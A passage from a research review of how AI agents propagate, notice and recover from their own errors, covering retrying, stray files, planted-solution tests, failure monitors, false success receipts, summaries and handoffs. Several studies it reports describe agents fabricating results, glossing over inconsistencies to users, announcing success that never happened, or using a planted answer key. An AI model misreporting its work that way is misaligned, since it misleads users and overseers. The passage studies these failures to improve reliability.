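Qwen3 models with reasoning thus resisted wrong replies in the sum task but were vulnerable to wrong drafts here. The difference may depend on whether a model can ignore its history. It can in the sum task, because the prompt still contains the dictionary and all the words so far, which are enough to work out the total. But Cheng and colleagues' instructions tell the model to look at the draft first. An agent is closer to this second situation, since it has to read its earlier commands and their results to know what it has already done.

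Gemini 2.5 Pro had a short reasoning phase in the tests by Nam and colleagues, but wrong earlier answers still lowered its accuracy on geometry problems. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that additional context, even without planted errors, makes models reason more briefly and check their work less often. If that also happens in agents, the protection from reasoning could weaken as a run gets longer.

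### Trimming old turns

If turns containing errors do harm, removing them from the prompt should help. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B by keeping only the most recent turns of the sum task. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model remained accurate. But the sum task suits this method unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, while an agent may still need an instruction from 50 turns ago.

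Huang, Choshen and colleagues (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 2026) tested several ways of trimming the history of real conversations between people and chatbots. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, or kept only the last exchange. Another model often rated the answers as good as those based on the full history, which was about eight times as long. Deleting the whole history made the answers clearly worse.

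Huang and colleagues also found that in 14% of turns, GPT-5.2 had carried over something unsuitable from an earlier reply, such as faulty code or an invented fact. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 cases of the three most common kinds disappeared, so length alone doesn't explain them. Some drop was to be expected, though, because a model can hardly carry over code that is no longer in its prompt. Some of the cases might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

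Removing only the wrong turns would not remove every source of later errors. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces some 70 to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to earlier replies, including some that looked correct but misled the model later. A filter also has to recognise which turns are wrong. When Cheng and colleagues had models filter the drafts before using them, this usually recovered part of the lost accuracy but at least doubled the computation.

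Trimming turns from an agent's context also risks deleting the agent's only record of a file it created or an order it placed.

### Retrying after a failed attempt

Many agents that fail at a task try again with the failed attempt still in the prompt. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, May 2026) presents a mathematical theory of how this makes later attempts more likely to fail. An attempt consists of T steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt, and with the same higher probability, ε₁, in every later attempt, no matter how many have failed. Steps are otherwise independent.

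The first attempt then succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, and each later one with the lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

If the agent clears its context before each retry, every attempt has the same chance of success as the first, p₀, and the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. When K is at least 2, this is always higher than the chance without clearing. Yang's main practical conclusion, that an agent should clear its context before retrying, therefore follows from the assumption that a failed attempt in the prompt raises the error rate.

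Yang applies the theory to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of programming tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had independently had a 76.1% chance of success on every task, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The theory gives 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%. For attempts of eight steps, that means the error rate per step rises about sevenfold after a failure. But Yang calculated p₀ and p₁ from the 76.1% and 81.2% success rates, so the match doesn't test the theory.

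Differences between tasks could produce the same gap. The tasks an agent fails at first are harder on average, so it is likely to fail them again even with an empty context. Two agents in Yang's data started each attempt with no earlier failures in the prompt. One of them solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. Independent attempts at the first-attempt success rate would have solved 86.7%. This 37-point gap is twice as large as the one Yang attributes to contamination.

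The theory also assumes that each attempt starts in the same environment, but a stale lock or a half-applied migration from the first attempt would still be there for the second. Yang's separate formula for the best number of steps per attempt is unsafe to use, because its proof contains a sign error and the formula gives the worst number of steps for the expression it was meant to optimise.

### Errors in real agent runs

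The sum task has no environment for the model to damage. A wrong reply changes the transcript, but the dictionary and the words remain correct. The task therefore shows how earlier errors in the transcript affect a model's next answer, but not how a damaged environment would affect it.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected real agent runs with every step labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents working in a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

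Self-conditioning, a broken file that makes each following command fail, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can each produce this pattern. Suppose agents get 1% of steps wrong in nine tasks out of ten and 50% wrong in the tenth, and no step affects any other. The next step is then wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, close to the real figures for software engineering. This mixture is invented, but it shows that a higher error rate after a wrong step doesn't establish that one error causes the next.

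Two studies of individual runs give some further evidence. Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Sinha and colleagues manually reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20 to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating a search that hadn't worked. Both studies inferred causes from a sequence of events, and those inferences may be wrong.

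A controlled test has to vary the history and the environment separately. For example, it can give an agent the damaged files without the transcript of how they were damaged, as the benchmark Recovery-Bench does.

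## Noticing that something is wrong

An agent must notice the residue of its earlier errors before it can repair the damage. A sign of the residue must appear in the agent's observations, and the agent must treat that sign as odd and then investigate. Any of these steps can fail on its own.

Suppose an earlier run left a file called `orders_copy.db` in a project folder, and the tests now read that copy instead of the real database. An agent that never lists the folder won't see the file. An agent that lists the folder only to find the test script may overlook it. Another may note in its reasoning that the file looks unfamiliar but run the tests anyway.

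### Error messages and plausible wrong values

An error message is easy to act on because it appears right after the command that failed, contains a word such as "error" or "denied", and often names the file concerned. A wrong value is harder to detect because it has the same format as a right one. If a tool returns a price of 41.20 instead of 14.20, the agent can detect the error only by comparing the price with something else, such as an earlier quote. A stray file is harder still to notice, because the command that lists it succeeds and the listing is accurate. The agent can tell that the file is out of place only if it already has an expectation of what the folder should contain.

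Several experiments from 2026 compare these cases by making tools fail on purpose, which only approximates the effects of an agent's own errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents reacted more to whether a call had failed than to what it returned. They missed inconsistent content in 41% of trials, and in some of those they glossed over the inconsistency when reporting to the user. But noticing a fault didn't guarantee recovery. Agents recovered in 39.9% of trials with a missing tool, which is hard to overlook, and in 60.4% of trials with silently corrupted data.

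In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6 to 26% of the runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently giving a result it had never obtained. These fabrications began when the agent accepted bad data before any retry, so better retrying alone would not have prevented them. *When Tools Fail* (2026) describes a test in which a date-conversion tool returned a corrupted value. One model detected the error, called the tool again and got a clean answer, while another passed the bad value on to later steps.

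Agents can also see a sign that something is wrong and misread it. *STT-Arena* (2026) changes the situation mid-task, for example by blocking a route. Models often retried the blocked route without checking what had changed. When they did adapt, they often failed to check whether the final state met the task's requirements.

Ordinary software tests may not catch an agent's silent failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) describes a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. The tests kept passing through most incidents, and people looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. In the most dangerous cases, the model turned an error message into fluent, plausible text for the user, which removed the sign that something had failed.

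### An experiment with planted solutions

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured separately whether agents see something unexpected and whether they act on it. They planted a complete solution to the task in each agent's environment. Their name for the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations is environmental curiosity. (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would reserve "curiosity" for systems that improve a predictive model of their environment as they act.)

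The experiment used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified is a set of real problems in software projects. For both, the researchers put a file named `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, agents handle messages, payments and other everyday tasks through simulated apps. The researchers gave these agents a command that, according to its help text, "returns the complete solution to this task".

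A run counts as a discovery if the output of some command shows the agent that the solution exists. It counts as an interaction if the agent issues a command that refers to the solution, for example to read or execute it. Each agent attempted every task ten times. If c of n attempts include an interaction, the chance of at least one among k attempts drawn at random is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaged over all tasks, this gives interaction@k, and discovery@k works the same way. An agent that opens the file in 4 of 10 attempts scores 0.4 at k = 1 and 0.67 at k = 2.

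The table gives both measures at k = 1, as percentages of all runs. The researchers had trained this version of Command A Reasoning further on terminal tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: found | used | SWE-Bench: found | used | AppWorld: found | used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 98.2 | 17.4 | 97.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning | 79.7 | 50.3 | 93.9 | 14.8 | 90.8 | 6.3 |

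The "used" columns also count runs in which the agent never saw the solution, so they understate how often agents used a solution they had found. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 46% of the runs that found it, and the other two models did so in about 63%. The paper's conclusion that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover doesn't hold for those two models on that benchmark, but it does hold for all three models on the other benchmarks.

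The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 44.5 to 55.9%, but added only 1.0 point on SWE-Bench and 2.6 on AppWorld.

### What made agents more likely to investigate

When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its use of the solution rose from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17% on SWE-Bench, but stayed near zero on AppWorld.

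In every comparison on SWE-Bench, agents with both a dedicated file editor and the command line used the solution less often than agents with only the command line. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing without first looking around. But these agents also solved more of the original tasks.

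How often gpt-oss-120b used the solution also depended on the prompt. It did so in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs with a basic prompt, 29% when told to explore first, and 37% when told to investigate every file before starting. All the Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from runs with this last prompt.

Narrow training reduced investigation on AppWorld. A version of Command A Reasoning trained on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of AppWorld runs, compared with 6.3% for the version trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. The AppWorld-trained version solved more tasks on the first attempt but slightly fewer within ten attempts. But training on similar tasks can also increase use of the solution. On SWE-Bench, a version trained on software repair used it more often than the terminal version did.

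Engländer and colleagues suggest that models learn to look for what they expect because tool outputs in training examples nearly always fit the plan. They tried three kinds of training to counter this, including one that removed files during a run and put them back, but none raised the interaction rates.

### Whether the agents were avoiding a cheat

An agent might leave a planted answer alone because using it looks like cheating, or because it suspects a trap. To test this, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to classify the runs in which an agent found the answer but didn't use it. GLM-4.7 assigned each run to one of five categories based on the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after each time it saw the answer.

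It found no run in which the agent rejected the solution as a possible trap. For any model and benchmark, agents said in at most 4.9% of the runs that they preferred to solve the task themselves. On SWE-Bench, agents never mentioned the solution in over 96% of the runs. But on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the file and did nothing about it in 44.6% of such runs, so failing to see the file can't explain all of the gap.

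These results make deliberate avoidance unlikely as the main cause, but they don't rule it out. There was no separate category for cheating, and a model trained not to take shortcuts might pass over an answer without giving a reason. The file's name apparently mattered little, since gpt-oss-120b used the solution about as often when it was in a file called `README.md`, which looks less like an answer key.

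In another test, the agent received a message when it found the file, with a question about whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. This suggests many agents could use the information but didn't stop to consider it. When the task instructions included finding and executing the file, use rose to 95%. That result is weaker evidence against the cheating explanation, because the instructions also gave the agent permission to use the file.

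The rates in this experiment can't predict how often agents overlook residue, because a helpful file is only a stand-in for a hazardous one. Ignoring a half-finished migration may cause data loss, whereas an agent that ignores a solution only misses an easy success. Residue also rarely has a label, and its name and style may look familiar if the agent made it. Some residue is hard to miss, however, such as a stale lock that blocks the next command. All three models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

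### Undetected changes in longer tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues studied what goes wrong as tasks get longer. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They used a language model to assign a cause to each of the 1,995 failures.

The "environment" category includes cases where an agent believes a command changed something when it didn't, for example after the system refused permission, and cases where it misses a change that did happen. This category accounted for 17.3% of failures in operating-system tasks and 11.3% in website tasks. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it accounted for 44.3% of operating-system failures, although some captions in the paper name older models.

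The figures don't isolate undetected changes, because the category also covers outside disturbances such as slow pages and pop-ups. A separate category, for errors that build up over a run, includes agents that treat a failed command as successful, which is nearly the same mistake as missing a change. The language model that labelled the runs almost never chose this second category. Its labels agreed well with one person's on 40 failed runs, but the two people who labelled a set of 40 agreed less well with each other.

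Individual runs show more clearly how an agent misses a sign. In one, the agent redirected a list of files into a new file, so nothing appeared on the screen. It took the empty screen to mean there were no files and answered 0. In another, a web agent tried to open an address that didn't work, noted the error page and then requested the same address twice more.

Successful runs can also contain such mistakes. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 31,264 runs by six models on tool-use tasks in OpenClaw, an agent harness. Of the 31,135 runs that passed the task's automatic test, it labelled 2,904 (9.3%) as anomalous. Typically, the agent wrote a file before resolving an ambiguity or made a firm claim on weak evidence. In the rarest of the five types of anomaly, the agent saw an error, ignored it and went on to riskier actions. This type is the closest to missed residue.

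A language model produced these labels too. They matched people's judgements on 93.3% of 300 runs, but labelling every run normal would have matched on 91.7%, because 275 of the runs were normal. The two human annotators agreed on 92.7%. The 9.3% is therefore a rough estimate of how often runs with a passing result contain a questionable step. OpenClawBench has no separate count of changes that agents failed to detect.

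### When an outside monitor can catch a failure

If agents overlook signs of a problem in their own observations, a separate program could watch for them. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what such monitors can detect before, during and after a run. It measures failure detection by the chance that a monitor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. A chance of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the paper sets 0.70 as the threshold for a useful warning.

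On 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench, no monitor reached 0.70 at any point, even with the whole run available. On 376 programming runs from SWE-Gym, a monitor reached 0.742 after the first quarter of each run. But the size of the run so far predicted failure at least as well, because failed runs there were shorter. The size of the first quarter also indicates how long the whole run will be, which is information a monitor wouldn't have while the agent was still working. The result therefore doesn't show that a live monitor could predict failure that early.

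Models also had trouble finding the mistake afterwards. In 126 failed runs, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step 45.2% of the time, and newer models did so 45 to 50% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also altered the records of real runs so that a step appeared to use an outdated version of a file. With false alarms held to 5%, monitors caught only 6 to 12% of these stale reads. The researchers treat this test as a diagnostic, not as evidence about real failures, because the edits left a mark that a simple rule could detect perfectly.

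Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, likewise found that much of the reported success of failure monitors comes from simple regularities. In their data, failed runs were longer than successful ones, whereas in SWE-Gym they were shorter. A monitor that relies on length could therefore fail badly in a new setting.

False alarms are another problem. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to detect anomalous runs. It found 81% of them, and 66% of its alarms were correct. GPT-5.4, without special training, found the same share, but only 29% of its alarms were correct. Since 14.8% of the test runs were anomalous, these figures imply that the trained detector wrongly flagged about 7% of normal runs.

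If only 1% of runs were anomalous and the detector's error rates stayed the same, then in 10,000 runs it would catch 81 of the 100 anomalous ones and raise about 720 false alarms. Only about one alarm in ten would be correct. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such monitors to rank runs for human review.

### Checks at the start of work and before deletion

An agent can look for residue before it relies on a folder:

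- Write down what should be there, based on the task and any notes from earlier runs. Without this, an extra file is just another name in the list.
- List the folder with `ls -la`, which includes the hidden files that plain `ls` leaves out. In a Git project, `git status --short --ignored` also shows changed files, files that Git doesn't track and files it has instructions to ignore.
- Compare the two lists and open any unknown file that could affect the task. The agent should read such a file, not execute it.
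- Read important settings back from the disk, and check for programs that are still running. For example, `lsof -i :3000` shows whether an old web server still holds port 3000.

Before a deletion, the agent needs to check the exact target. For the stray folder named `~` in ana's project, the checks could run like this:

1. `target='./~'` stores the name once, so that every later command uses the same one.
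2. `realpath -- "$target"` follows any links and prints the real location. The result should be `/home/ana/project/~`. Anything outside the project is a reason to stop.
3. `find "$target" | wc -l` counts the folder and everything in it. The answer should be 2, for the folder itself and the empty `backup` folder inside it. Ana's home directory would probably give thousands.
4. `find "$target" -type l` lists symbolic links inside the folder. On Windows, `dir /AL /S` also lists junctions, which led the mirror script into the live project.
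5. `rm -r -- "$target"` deletes the folder. If a new shell has lost the variable, `rm` fails.

The path from step 2 is only for comparison. If the target is itself a link, deleting the resolved path would remove the real folder at the other end.

Some evidence suggests that agents do better when they explore before acting. In tests by Engländer and colleagues, an instruction to do so raised gpt-oss-120b's success on the original benchmarks by 2.6 points on average. On Terminal-Bench, the instruction to investigate every file raised its success from 40.0% to 44.5%. These gains are small and come from one model. The benchmarks also didn't contain anything left over from earlier runs, so the improvement probably reflects a better understanding of the task.

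On SWE-Bench, agents that used the planted solution typically did so within the first quarter of the run. Agents may seldom return to a file they passed over early, which is a reason to put the check at the start.

None of these experiments tested checks before deletion. The support for such checks comes from the incidents. In several of them, a resolved path or a file count would have shown that the target was wrong. But an agent can overlook the result of a check, as it can any other observation. A harness can make the comparison itself. For instance, it can require the agent to state the expected location and number of files, and refuse the deletion if either doesn't match what it finds.

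## When the agent's history and the real state disagree

Pakhomov and colleagues varied an agent's history and its environment separately to learn what happens when the history is wrong. They found that an agent can do worse with a history edited to look clean than with one that still shows the mistake.

### Four versions of the same history

The method relies on frozen states, each of which saves the record and the world at one moment in a task. The researchers can restore a frozen state as often as they like, change either the record or the world, and let a model, which they call the receiver, continue from there.

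In their first experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in the slots of a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each slot. The agent uses tools to look up the right values. The researchers took 319 states from about two-thirds of the way through a task, each after the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from every state for up to 24 steps. The recovery score is the share of the next few unfinished slots (usually three) that hold the right value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counts as unfinished.

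In one of these states, the agent had entered C1795 in row 2, column 4, where C4801 was correct. The grid contained C1795 in all four versions, and only the history differed. The last column gives the average recovery over all states and both models.

| Version | What the receiver sees | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Original (O) | The agent enters C1795 and the tool accepts it | 50.1% |
| Falsified (F) | The agent enters C4801 and the tool accepts it | 43.7% |
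| Truthful note (T) | The original history, then a note that C1795 is wrong, C4801 is correct and the slot still holds C1795 | 65.8% |
| Neutral note (N) | The original history, then a note of the same length with no information about the task | 50.6% |

The neutral note is there because any extra message at the end of a history might change what a model does next. It made almost no difference here. The falsified version has no extra note, so the right comparison for it is the original history. The researchers had fixed one summary number before collecting the data, the difference between the two effects:

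D = (T − N) − (F − O) = (65.8 − 50.6) − (43.7 − 50.1) = 15.2 − (−6.4) = 21.6

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points, and the falsification lowered it by 6.4. D is the difference between these two effects. Its 95% interval runs from 18.2 to 25.1 points, and D was positive for both models.

The 6.4-point loss matters more in practice than D does. Writing the truthful note requires the correct value, which the software that manages an agent's history usually doesn't have. But that software can easily produce a history in which a failed step looks finished.

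### Why the falsified history did harm

The models did worse with the falsified history than with the original, even though the falsified history contains the right answer and removes an error that might encourage further errors through self-conditioning. A model that simply copied values from its history would do better with the falsified version.

One explanation is that a receiver uses its history to decide what work remains. If the history shows that the agent has filled a slot correctly, the receiver has no reason to go back to it, and the wrong value stays. This would account for only the 2.3 points of the 6.4-point loss that came from the slot in question. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the other 4.1 points, which came from other slots.

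Most of the gain from the truthful note came from the slot named in it, which contributed 11.6 of the 15.2 points. In a separate set of runs, the full note raised recovery by 16.5 points over the original history, and a note with only the correct value raised it by 11.7. A note that identified the incorrect entry but gave no replacement had no clear effect. So even a specific warning that something is wrong may not be enough to help an agent recover.

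The researchers also corrected the grid itself. In this set of runs, falsifying the history lowered performance by 5.5 points when the grid still held the wrong value. After the correction, the drop was 1.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference was clear for Claude Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.5.

Pakhomov and colleagues list several limits. The truthful note differs from the falsified call in more than truth. It comes from the user rather than the agent, stands at the end of the history, leaves the error visible, and implies that work remains. The experiment did not include a false note or a truthful correction inside the agent's own call, which would help separate these influences. It also tested only two models. Both continued histories that other models had produced, so the result applies more directly to a handoff than to an agent reading its own past. Finally,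 71% of the continuations used all 24 steps, so some agents might have caught up with more time. But D was already 26 points after six steps, when nearly all of the agents were still working.

### True and false receipts

The second experiment used AppWorld, the set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. GPT-5.5 worked on each of 65 tasks until it first changed the database, for example by creating an email draft, and the researchers stopped it there. They restored the database from either just before or just after the change, and either kept the original confirmation ("Draft created") or replaced it with an error message that no data had changed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task twice for each of the four combinations. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

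| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure receipt | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success receipt lowered the agents' success rate by 17 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10 when the change was present, a difference of 27 points. When the receipt was accurate, the agents did almost as well after a failed step (45.4%) as after a successful one (48.8%).

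Six more models went through the same test. Of all eight models, six showed the pattern clearly, GPT-5 showed it at a looser statistical threshold, and GPT-4o-mini didn't show it.

When the history contained a success receipt, the agents sent the same request again in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was present, so they must often have picked up something about the database's real state rather than relying only on the receipt. But a false failure receipt could still lead to duplicate rows. In 40 of the tasks, the change had added a new row to the database. When that row was present but the history contained a failure receipt, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the receipt was true. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 19% and 11%, too close to establish a difference.

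The wording may have contributed to these duplicates, because the error message explicitly denied that any data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's ordinary reply. A test using receipts with matching content would show how much of the effect comes only from whether the receipts are true.

### How often such mismatches arise

Pakhomov and colleagues created the mismatches themselves, so their success rates don't measure how common the problem is, but their source data give some indication. The AgentCE-Bench states came from 1,350 runs, and the agent called the task done in 1,074 of them. In 393 of those 1,074 runs (37%), the environment held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed. These receipts were accurate, since the tool had stored the value. In AppWorld, by contrast, all 72 writes with a success receipt had taken effect.

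Many commands in real command-line tools ask for a confirmation or a passphrase before they act, but agents usually assume that a call has finished its work once it returns. *RECEIPT* (2026) points out that a skipped action can still return the status code for success. When a tool also reported to the agent what the command was waiting for, false claims of success by five models fell from 34 to 9. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) covers the opposite mismatch, in which an action takes effect but the call returns an error or times out. It recommends checking for the intended result before any retry.

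Agents also add false claims to the history. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld were cases in which the agent announced success but the database showed otherwise. For an agent that takes over the task, such an announcement is much like a tool's confirmation of a change that is missing from the database.

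### A false "done" mark in tracked task state

Some harnesses keep a separate list of steps and their status, so the agent doesn't have to work out from its history what it has finished. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how firmly such a list should steer the agent. In their simulated projects, a user asks for steps such as choosing a supplier or sending a request for quotes, often out of order, and cancels or repeats some of them. A 44-turn episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every step it should and no others.

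In one experiment on ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B without a reasoning phase succeeded in 38% of episodes when it had only the conversation, 55% when it also had an accurate checklist, 84% when it received an instruction at each turn such as "already done", and 98% when a gate also refused any action the task state ruled out. An accurate record was thus not enough by itself. In one episode, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then carried out the step again.

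With such strong steering, however, success depends on the tracked state being correct. When Zhang and colleagues randomly corrupted that state in 15-step projects with the gate in place, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 corruptions per episode, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with more than six.

Episodes with exactly one corruption show which kind did the damage. At the two lowest corruption rates:

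- A false "done" mark led to failure in all 12 cases.
- Losing a correct "done" mark led to failure in 7 of 14.
- Losing a dependency between two steps led to failure in none of 16.

When the user asks for a step that is falsely marked "done", the software reports the step as finished. The agent usually accepts this, even though the conversation contains no receipt for the step, so the work never happens and no error message appears. A lost "done" mark causes harm less consistently, because it matters only if the user mentions the step again or asks for something that depends on it.

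The sample is small, with only twelve cases from one model, and the scoring is strict because a single missed step fails the episode. Still, the result points in the same direction as the AppWorld result, that a false record of success leads to skipped work.

Zhang and colleagues kept an append-only log of receipts for accepted actions, which the corruption didn't touch. At the two lowest corruption rates, rebuilding the list's "done" marks from this log would have restored the right decision at 146 of the 148 points where corruption had changed it. They calculated this afterwards and did not rerun the agent. The repair also works only because every receipt in the log was true. A success receipt for an action that never took effect would put the false mark back on the list.

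### Summarising a long history

Pakhomov and colleagues tested single edits and not whole summaries, but their results suggest that when a harness compacts a long conversation, the summary shouldn't present a problem as solved while its effects remain in the environment. For example, the agent that tried to raise a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds never saved the file, so the entry "Raised the time limit to 60" would mislead whoever reads it. A better entry would be "The editing tool confirmed 60, but the file still contained 30 when last read", because the next reader would know what to fix.

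Current summaries often go beyond what the tools returned. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) analysed AppWorld runs that used the OpenClaw harness's summariser. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and three contradicted a tool output. In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summariser recorded a decision to leave out meditation, so the agent deleted that line instead of changing the answer to "no".

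Most of the unsupported material was about the future. Up to 68% of the entries under "Open TODOs" had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. Min and Chen used a second model to remove entries without a source, which raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 points. But entries with a source were only slightly more likely to be correct (92.2%) than those without one (90.6%). The filter would also keep an entry based on a false success receipt, because the receipt is itself a tool output, so catching that error requires checking the real state.

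Summaries can also do harm by leaving things out. In *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), 12 models cut an agent's history to about a tenth of its length, and the same agent then continued from the same environment. The agent had previously solved every task in all three attempts. With the summaries, it solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some of this drop may have other causes, since the agent had no more steps than the original run had needed, and an agent can still fail a task it has solved three times.

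Among the failed runs, agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when the summary had omitted something critical. When the summary stated a guess as fact, agents were more likely to stop early with a wrong result than to run out of steps.

How much a summary must contain depends on what the environment already preserves. In programming tasks, Chen and colleagues also let the agent continue with no history. At the three-quarter mark, it solved 71.9% of tasks from the partly finished project and only 15.6% from the untouched one. Adding a summary to the partly finished project raised success to 86.1%. In web research, where the findings existed only in the conversation, success with a summary fell from 52.9% when the history was cut early to 34.6% when it was cut late. A summariser can therefore say less about what is in the files and more about what isn't, such as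 rejected approaches and doubts about earlier results.

### Handing a task to another agent

An agent that takes over a task benefits from knowing its history. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and let other agents take over the same files with different amounts of information. Giving the successor the full log or a set of notes, rather than the files alone, reduced its median number of actions and observations by 20 to 59%. The share of solved tasks rose by 1 to 15 percentage points, though the smaller gains were not statistically clear.

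Notes also lose some of the useful information in the complete history. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested six models with a structured summary of the task's state, an equally long excerpt from the end of the conversation, or the full history. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52% of the tasks with the summary, 45% with the excerpt and 58% with the full history. The other five models also did best with the full history.

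These benefits depend on the handed-over account being true. OpenAI's Codex prompts the model to write a "handoff summary for another LLM", according to the compaction instructions reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Codex then introduces the summary to the next model with an instruction to build on the earlier work and avoid duplicating it. That is sensible if the summary is right, but if the summary wrongly lists a step as finished, the instruction gives the next model a reason to skip that step. KC and Budathoki instead presented the notes as historical evidence, not established fact, and told successors to verify the files before relying on them. Their experiment varied the amount of history but not this wording, so it can't show how much the warning helped. The same caution applies to notes kept between runs and to histories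 that still describe changes a rollback has undone.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a stricter kind of handoff in *Do Not Restart*. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt, and a second model takes over after the payment. Before that model proposes anything, the software records what is fixed (the choice of invoice and the completed payment) and what is still open (sending the receipt). It then rejects any plan that would pay again or fail to send the receipt, and accepts the task as finished only when the live system returns evidence that the receipt was delivered.

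In tests across five environments, this let a cheaper model do the early work and a stronger one finish. Accuracy was about the same as when the stronger model did everything, at 22 to 35% of the cost. But the software can enforce only the obligations it has recorded. In an independent check, it had recorded 62 of 68 required changes. If it misses one at the handoff, the second model can leave that work undone and still pass every test. Its list of completed work also comes from earlier receipts, so a false receipt could make it protect a payment that never happened.

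## Repeating or finishing interrupted work without adding damage

Suppose an online shopping agent writes a program to add a product to the cart, save a delivery address and place the order. If the order fails because the agent left out the payment card by mistake, the product is still in the cart and the address is still in the user's account. This is a partial execution, in which a block of actions fails after some of its changes have taken effect.

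Only the third call appears in the error message. If the agent adds the card and runs the whole program again, it orders two copies of the product and the account lists the same address twice. Running only the third call again would order one copy.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) looked for such cases in 13,988 recorded runs on AppWorld, where many agents work by writing Python code. The researchers found 1,897 failed code blocks with at least one data-changing call (a write) before the line that failed. In 70.6% of them, the agent rewrote the code and made those calls again. Some repeated calls are harmless, so the researchers also had to examine what happened to the data.

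### How often recoveries did harm

AppWorld runs can be replayed exactly. Trofimov and Novikov drew 200 failed blocks from a slightly enlarged set of 1,917, re-executed the recorded code and saved the database at three moments:

- snapshot A, just before the failed block
- snapshot B, just after it
- snapshot C, at the end of the run

A difference between A and B confirms that the failed block changed something. The difference between B and C shows what the agent did afterwards. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the task didn't allow it. For example, choosing a different product in the cart was not harmful, but buying the wrong one was.

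The researchers used the snapshots to confirm 145 partial executions and could judge the outcome in 143. In 30 of these, the recovery did damage that remained at the end of the run. Models released before 2025 produced half of the 200 blocks but 1,403 of the 1,917. Correcting for this gives an estimate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6 to 34.4%.

| Model | Harmful recoveries, out of confirmed cases | Duplications | Deletions | Wrong first-time writes |
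|---|---|---|---|---|
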